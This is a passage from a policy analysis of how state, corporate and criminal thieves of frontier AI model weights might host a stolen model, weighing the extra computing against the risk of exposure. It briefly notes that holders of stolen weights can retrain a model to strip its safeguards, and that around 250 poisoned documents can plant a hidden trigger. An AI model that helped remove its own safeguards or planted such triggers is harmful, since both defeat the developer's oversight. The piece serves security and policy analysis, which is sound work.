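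The case is a limited guide to how the thief of a model would behave. The hackers' other software was unsophisticated and mostly open source, so they exposed few valuable tools. They used a service that anyone could buy, so they had no stolen file to protect. The campaign exposed only one set of targets, whereas a model that served a whole agency could expose all of the agency's work. It is also unclear whether the agency behind the hackers approved their use of an American service, since contractors often do such work and may take more risks than their employers would like.

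### Is a stolen model a tool or a secret?

A stolen model has something in common with both a hacker's server and a state archive.

| | Rented attack server | Stolen copy of a released model | Stolen copy of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to put it abroad | To hide where an attack comes from | To get more chips | To get more chips |
| What rivals can already use | Similar servers from any hosting company | The same model, with the developer's restrictions | Nothing equivalent for some months |
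| What discovery reveals | The targets and methods of one operation | The theft and the prompts | The theft, the prompts and a breach of the developer's most secret work |

The best argument for treating the weights as expendable is that the thief still has a copy at home if a server is seized. States also risk secrets more valuable than a server. Their hackers sometimes exploit a software flaw that nobody else knows about, even though the target may discover it and the software's maker may then fix it. A state that does this has decided that using the flaw is worth more than keeping it secret.

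A state can use a stolen model without running it abroad. Analysts can use it in a guarded building. Hackers have to reach somebody else's machine to exploit a hidden flaw, but they can keep the model at home and rent servers only for the connection to their targets. State hackers already divide their work in a similar way, connecting to targets through cheap machines while the staff work somewhere safer. This doesn't help a state that lacks the chips to run the model at home, which is the only case in which renting servers to run it abroad offers much.

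How expendable a model is also depends on which models anyone can download. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 on a simulated company network that an attacker needed 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times out of ten.

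The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their results are closer to what a thief could achieve than what an ordinary customer could. Someone who holds the weights can retrain a model to ignore its safeguards. The comparison suggests that a stolen American model would still have been valuable in the summer of 2026, at least for hacking, and that a state would have had good reason to guard it. But ten attempts on one simulated network are a small sample, and a better open model could soon erase the difference.

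Chinese law does not settle how Beijing would classify stolen model weights. Officials decide what counts as a state secret, and they could include the weights under science and technology or state security work. Article 31 would then keep the file off any unclassified system. An intelligence service could also leave the weights unclassified and treat only the theft as secret. That would make the file legally easier to place abroad, but anyone who recognised it there would also discover the theft.

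A company that stole a model on its own initiative might never tell the officials who make these decisions. No official would then have classified the model as a state secret, so the secrecy law would not stop the company from running it on a rented server in Malaysia.

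## Which thieves would accept the risk

A thief that no secrecy law restrains still has to decide whether the extra computing is worth the danger. With the separate exposures combined into one, the comparison in the opening section becomes a short rule. A thief should rent abroad when

*G* > Δ*p* × *L*

As before, *G* is the thief's gain from renting and *L* is what the thief loses if exposed. Δ*p* is how much renting adds to the probability of exposure at home.

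### The rule with invented numbers

Suppose two states have stolen the same model. For each, full use of it is worth 100 units, exposure would mean losing 100 units, and renting servers abroad adds 0.3 to the probability of exposure. The states differ only in how many chips they have at home.

| | Well-supplied state | State short of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Needs met at home | 90% | 5% |
| Gain from renting | 10 | 95 |
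| Expected loss (0.3 × 100) | 30 | 30 |
| Break-even added risk (gain ÷ 100) | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Choice | Stay home | Rent |

Only the state short of chips rents foreign servers. It would still rent if its opponents doubled the added risk of detection to 0.6, and would give up only if detection were almost certain. A one-in-ten chance of detection is enough to keep the well-supplied state on servers at home.

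These numbers are based on the assumption that value rises in proportion to computing, which is often wrong. The first copy of a stolen model, used by the best analysts, is probably worth far more than the 625th. If the state short of chips could do the most valuable work at home and get more than 70 of the 100 units of value that way, renting would add less than 30, and even that state would not rent. Predicting whether a thief would rent therefore requires knowing what it wants the model for, as well as how many chips it has.

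### Five kinds of thief

The chip numbers below use the earlier example of a 1-trillion-parameter model, which needs sixteen H100s per copy. The choices attributed to thieves are judgments, since no thief has published its reasoning.

| Thief | Likely use | Chips needed | Home option | Cost of exposure | Probable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or military service with many chips at home (China) | Testing the model, analysis, hacking | 16 to 10,000 | Good | High: prompts, sources, and the route the thief used | Home |
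| Commercial laboratory given stolen weights | Training its own model, serving customers | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Partial, and it may already rent abroad | Sanctions, lost customers, lost chip supply | Home for the stolen file, with some risk-takers abroad |
| State short of chips (Russia, Iran, North Korea) | Analysis, hacking at scale | 16 to 10,000 | Enough for a few copies | Lower if already under heavy sanctions | Home for analysts, abroad for mass use |
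| State with data centers of its own or a host it trusts | Government analysis | 16 to several thousand | Good, unless a foreign partner runs the site | Loss of American chips and cooperation | Home or the trusted host |
| Criminal group or seller | Sale, extortion, fraud | None to a few hundred | Poor | Arrest, and a lower price for the file | Rented or hijacked machines, briefly |

### An intelligence service with chips at home

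A Chinese service might want an American model just to find out what it can do. In April 2026 testimony titled *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn pointed out that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so China would have to steal it to test it. A small team could run those tests on two servers at home, so the service would have no reason to rent servers abroad.

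Lohn also writes that Chinese officials are wary of foreign models partly because the models might contain triggers, cues that make a model behave differently. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in a model's training data can plant one. An intelligence service that suspected a trigger in a stolen model would want to run it on machines isolated from outside networks, where the model could do little harm if someone set off the trigger.

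Mass use is a harder case because running the model at home would take chips away from Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, so the loss would hurt those companies. Under the invented numbers, the state would still run the model at home if the chips it requisitioned gave it more than 70% of the value it wanted. The most likely exceptions are contractors, such as the hackers who used Anthropic's model for their attacks in 2025. They can't requisition chips, and if they are caught, much of the harm falls on their employers.

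### A commercial laboratory with stolen weights

A laboratory that received stolen weights from an intelligence service could sell access to the model under its own name. That would require thousands of chips and would let the original developer query the model for a fingerprint. The laboratory would be safer using the stolen model privately to write training material for its own model.

Figures on distillation give an idea of how much computing this would take. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and three Chinese companies. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that these amount to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If one copy of a stolen model on sixteen H100s wrote 2,000 tokens a second, an illustrative rate, fifty copies on 800 chips would write the same amount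 in 17 to 46 days. Based on Goldman's estimate of how slowly Huawei's chips run models, matching that speed would take perhaps 2,400 to 4,800 of them. A large Chinese company could probably spare those for a few weeks, and the stolen file would never have to leave the country.

The company could then train and run its own model abroad, as its competitors do. Investigators who seized that model would find that its weights did not match the American developer's, and any fingerprint that had carried over would be consistent with either distillation or theft.

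A company that used the stolen weights abroad could lose a lot. In September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. A firm caught with the actual weights would be unlikely to receive milder treatment. Alibaba, which has foreign customers and a subsidiary already on the Entity List, has more to lose from such penalties than a startup that sells only in China.

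The company doesn't bear the whole loss. Suppose that exposure causes a loss of 100 units, of which 40 fall on the company and 60 on the intelligence service that supplied the weights. If renting adds a 0.3 probability of exposure, the company's expected loss is 12 and the combined expected loss is 30. A company that gained 20 from renting would do it, although the company and the service together would be worse off. The service would presumably set conditions before handing over the file, but a company that stole the model by itself would face no such conditions.

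### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia's two leading AI developers, Yandex and Sberbank, rely on old chips. According to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story, Yandex's supercomputers and Sberbank's best one use Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Sberbank is negotiating to buy Chinese chips. Its chief executive, German Gref, called the difficulty of buying modern GPUs the biggest reason Russia lags behind the United States and China. He has an interest in blaming chips rather than his engineers, but import figures support his claim.

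Russian buyers get most such hardware through parallel import, meaning without the manufacturer's consent. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) relays figures from the Russian firm Kodik indicating that these imports fell from thousands of GPU servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Delivery times grew from two months to six. If "dozens" means fewer than a hundred servers with eight chips each, a year's imports could run at most 50 copies of the trillion-parameter model.

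If the 2,000 servers Russia imported in 2024 had eight chips each, they would hold 16,000 chips, more than the 10,000 in the mass-use example. But many of them probably had fewer or weaker chips, and they went to companies that still need them. Russia's government could seize enough for a large operation, but that would damage the country's AI industry far more than a similar seizure would damage China's.

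Ukrainian drones worsened the shortage in October 2026 by hitting three Yandex data centers and Sberbank's largest one. The four facilities accounted for about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex had restored most services by November but permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data. The newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

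The chips may be out of use for longer. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that all three Yandex supercomputers went out of service. Four specialists said the sites cool their machines with outside air, so soot from the fires could have settled on the circuit boards and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years. The specialists were judging from outside, and when the Reuters story appeared, neither company had said whether its supercomputers were damaged.

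For a thief at war, the risk of losing machines at home increases *G*. But two servers are easy to protect in a bunker, so the drones matter mainly to a thief who wants thousands of chips. Space and power would be less of a problem. Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* estimates Russia's total data center capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, and 10,000 H100s need less than 1% of that. UNIAN's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*, which relays a New York Times article, reports that Vladimir Putin has also approved a programme of data centers in Kuzbass and Yakutia, two distant mining regions where exhausted coal mines could shelter them. Russia would still have to obtain the chips for these data centers.

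Iran has much less computing power. Diario Las Américas' *La IA iraní bajo las bombas*, an opinion piece from the spring of 2026, describes Simorgh, launched in 2021, as the country's most powerful computer for AI, with a speed of 0.56 petaflops. If that figure refers to the high-precision arithmetic usually used to rank supercomputers, about 16 H100s have the same peak speed. Simorgh would be much slower than those H100s at inference, because newer chips have special circuits for it.

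Iranian buyers have paid up to three times the world price for GPUs on the grey market. At that markup, two H100 servers would cost about $1.5 million. Iran could easily afford that, but it would need a smuggler who could deliver them. Ten thousand chips would cost over $900 million, and no smuggler is likely to deliver that many. Iran may have other access to American hardware, since *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen, 2026) reports a link between Nvidia's AI chips and Iranian military operations.

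North Korea is under the same US chip embargo, so it is probably short of advanced chips too. Money would not be its main obstacle. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $3 per chip per hour, that is enough to rent 10,000 chips for more than five years. Its IT workers have also used false identities to get jobs at American companies, and the same skills would help it set up a front company.

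All three states could probably run one or a few copies at home, though Iran and North Korea would depend on smugglers. Analysts with sensitive questions would therefore have little reason to use foreign servers. For attacks on thousands of networks at once, computers at home might meet 5% of the need, as in the invented example, and the rule favours renting.

These states would still have trouble finding an operator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft block their cloud services in Iran. Elsewhere, the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP on computing for restricted companies allows about 47 copies per site. That might be useful to Iran, but Russia could run at least as many on a year of its reduced imports. Large-scale use would require a successful front company or a host that ignores American rules.

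### States with data centers of their own, or a host they trust

Nobody has accused the United Arab Emirates of stealing a model, but it is an example of how many chips a small state could acquire. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts of a planned site in Abu Dhabi could hold roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips, ten times the number in the mass-use example. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are partners in the project.

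Those partners would make the site a poor place to run a stolen model. A state that ran OpenAI's weights there would have to hide them from a company that helps run the project. It would also depend on Washington for its next shipment of chips, so it could lose the whole programme if it were exposed. Such a state can buy lawful access to most American models and would probably do so. If it did steal one, it could run it on a few servers in a government building instead.

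Data centers in the Gulf are also at risk of physical attack. Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi site in the spring of 2026, and by early April attacks had damaged some of Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and Dubai. A thief who rented servers in the Gulf to avoid drone attacks at home might still be exposed to them.

A state without enough chips might use those in a friendly country. For Russia, the obvious choice is China, where American court orders have little force and Russian companies already look for chips. China's government would also have less reason than Malaysia's to worry about blacklisting. But Chinese security services would want the weights for themselves and could order the server operator to cooperate. Using Chinese servers would make it less likely that the victim state could compel the operator to help, but much more likely that the weights would be stolen again.

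Russia might accept that exchange. If China copied the model, Russia would be sharing it with a partner, and the theft could stay secret from Washington. The prompts are a greater problem, because Russian intelligence also spies on China and could not safely ask a model in a Chinese data center about that work. Russia might use the Chinese servers for routine hacking and keep sensitive analysis at home.

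### Criminals and sellers

A criminal who sells stolen weights needs almost no computing. A buyer may want proof that the file works, but the seller could demonstrate it in a day on sixteen rented chips, which costs about $1,150 at $3 per chip per hour. An extortionist who threatens to publish the file could prove possession with a small piece of it. Neither would keep a server long enough for a slow investigation to find it in use.

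A group that wanted to use the model for fraud or hacking would need more chips for longer. In a September 2026 report that CNN cites, Google's threat intelligence group said that hackers with a range of motives, including extortion and theft of computing, target model weights and cloud computing allowances. A group that can steal both can run the model at another company's expense. Hultquist's account of criminals installing their own models on hacked cloud servers suggests that some already have the skills to do this.

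Going abroad adds little risk for such a group, because police can already raid its premises at home. Δ*p* is therefore small even if discovery is likely in both places. The consequences of exposure also differ. Criminals fear arrest, and a seller fears that the file will leak and lose its market value, but neither has diplomatic relations or a spy network to protect.

Criminals may not bother to steal weights. CNAS describes a group, Storm-2139, that resold stolen logins to Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models, which customers used to make sexual deepfakes. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A stolen login lets criminals use the developer's model on the developer's chips, though only until someone notices. Stealing the weights is worth the extra effort mainly for a group that wants to remove the safeguards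 permanently.

### Distillation and other substitutes for theft

Each of these thieves also has to compare a stolen model with what it could get in other ways, such as distillation. The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation is the "core" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knows about the campaigns. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models that several of these companies used.

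The six companies reached those models through cloud providers, through services that combine many models, and through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. According to the agencies, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anyone can download the model, so every state in the comparison can now use whatever Kimi K3 gained from Claude without having to hide a stolen file.

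The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They issued the advisory weeks before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*).

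How much distillation helps is also uncertain. CNAS compares the tokens taken from Claude with the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and says each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger. If the three companies split the tokens equally, each would have 50 billion to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times as many, which is about one order of magnitude. CNAS acknowledges that nobody can isolate the effect without training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. That could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

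Distillation suits a company short of chips better than theft does in one respect, because the developer's own servers produce the training material. But it has its own counterintelligence risks. The developer can read every prompt, and the agencies advise American companies to alter the answers they give suspected distillers. Help Net Security reports that companies can also send these users to a weaker model without telling them. A distiller may therefore train on bad material for weeks without knowing it.

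Some thieves cannot use distillation as a substitute for theft. Outsiders cannot query a model that its developer keeps internal, so theft is still the only way to get one. A state with few chips may also be unable to train on the answers it collects. Tom's Hardware reports concern that distillation may be helping Russia as well as China, and that buyers can obtain logs of other people's conversations with American models. Training on those logs still takes chips.

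Russia can more easily download Chinese models than steal American ones. According to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*, customers of the main Russian cloud platforms increased their use of foreign language models several-fold in 2026, with demand shifting to Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Gref put Russian models about half a year behind Chinese ones, and Chinese models half a year behind American ones. If he is right, stolen American weights would move Russia ahead by about a year, and it can already get half of that gain by downloading Chinese models for free.

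A state could instead rent the same foreign chips and run a downloaded open model on them. Suppose the open model is worth *v* units to the state, compared with 100 for the stolen one. Discovery would reveal only the state's prompts, a loss of 40, so the expected loss at an added risk of 0.3 would be 12. The stolen model run abroad is worth 70 after its expected loss of 30, so the open model is the better choice if *v* − 12 is more than 70, which means *v* is above 82.

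In the summer of 2026, open models fell short of 82% of a stolen model's value for hacking. In British and American tests of a simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed about 60% as many steps as the leading American models. For translating documents or summarising reports, an open model might easily exceed 82%. A careful state would then use the open model abroad for ordinary work and keep the stolen one at home for tasks that need it.

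### Front companies, short jobs and sanctions

Front companies make it harder to connect a server with the thief, so they lower Δ*p*. In the invented example, the well-supplied state would rent only if a front company removed more than two thirds of the added risk of 0.3. That would be hard, because a front company mainly protects against customer checks and legal orders. If half of the added risk came from covert access by an intelligence service, even a perfect front company would leave a risk of 0.15 and an expected loss of 15, which is more than the gain of 10.

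The grey market in model access shows that front companies can survive being caught. CNAS reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that resellers can return under new corporate names after enforcement. One reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of bans among its ordinary expenses. A reseller that loses an account loses only a little money, but a thief whose front company fails may expose the stolen model and everything the thief's staff asked it, so the thief cannot treat failure as a routine part of business.

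A short rental might end before anyone notices, but shortening the rental barely changes the ratio of risk to reward. By the earlier estimate from police records, the chance of seizure is about 12% over six months and 2% over one, and one month of use brings about a sixth of the gain. A short rental is more attractive only if the thief has a job that needs many chips at once, or if most of the model's value comes early.

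Searching a large amount of software for flaws before its owners fix them would be such a job. Renting ten thousand chips for two weeks would cost about $10 million at $3 per chip per hour. The same work would take 24 years on sixteen chips, or about six months on the 800 that a year of Russian imports might supply. But the few operators with ten thousand chips to rent may not want a customer for only two weeks, and their records of the job would remain after it ended.

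States already under heavy sanctions have less to lose from another round. Suppose sanctions and diplomatic damage account for 40 of a loss of 100, and exposed prompts and methods for the other 60. If existing sanctions reduce the 40 to 10, the total falls to 70 and the expected loss to 21. The well-supplied state would still use its own servers, but a state that can meet between 70% and 79% of its needs at home would now rent foreign ones.

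The United States imposes its chip embargo and its heaviest sanctions on many of the same countries. The embargo leaves Russia, Iran and North Korea with few chips, so they gain more from renting foreign servers, and the sanctions leave them with less to lose if caught. The states that would do the most to hide a stolen model at home are therefore mostly those with enough chips to run it there.

### When the work only moves to another host

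A thief compares foreign hosts with each other as well as with home. Suppose that renting in one country adds 0.3 to the probability of exposure, renting in another adds 0.4, and exposure would mean a loss of 100. If inspections in the first country raise its figure to 0.9, the lowest added risk abroad rises only to 0.4, and the thief's expected loss rises from 30 to 40. A thief who gains 35 from renting abroad would give up, while one who gains 95 would move to the second country.

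Small users can find another host in days, so Malaysia's pressure on Megaspeed's landlords might stop few of them and mainly inconvenience large users, some of which are ordinary companies.

Some moves leave the victim state worse off. If a Russian front company left Johor for a Chinese data center, the Americans would lose most of their leverage over the operator, and Chinese intelligence could copy the model. The Americans might still prefer that to leaving the operation undisturbed in Malaysia, unless they were already reading its prompts.
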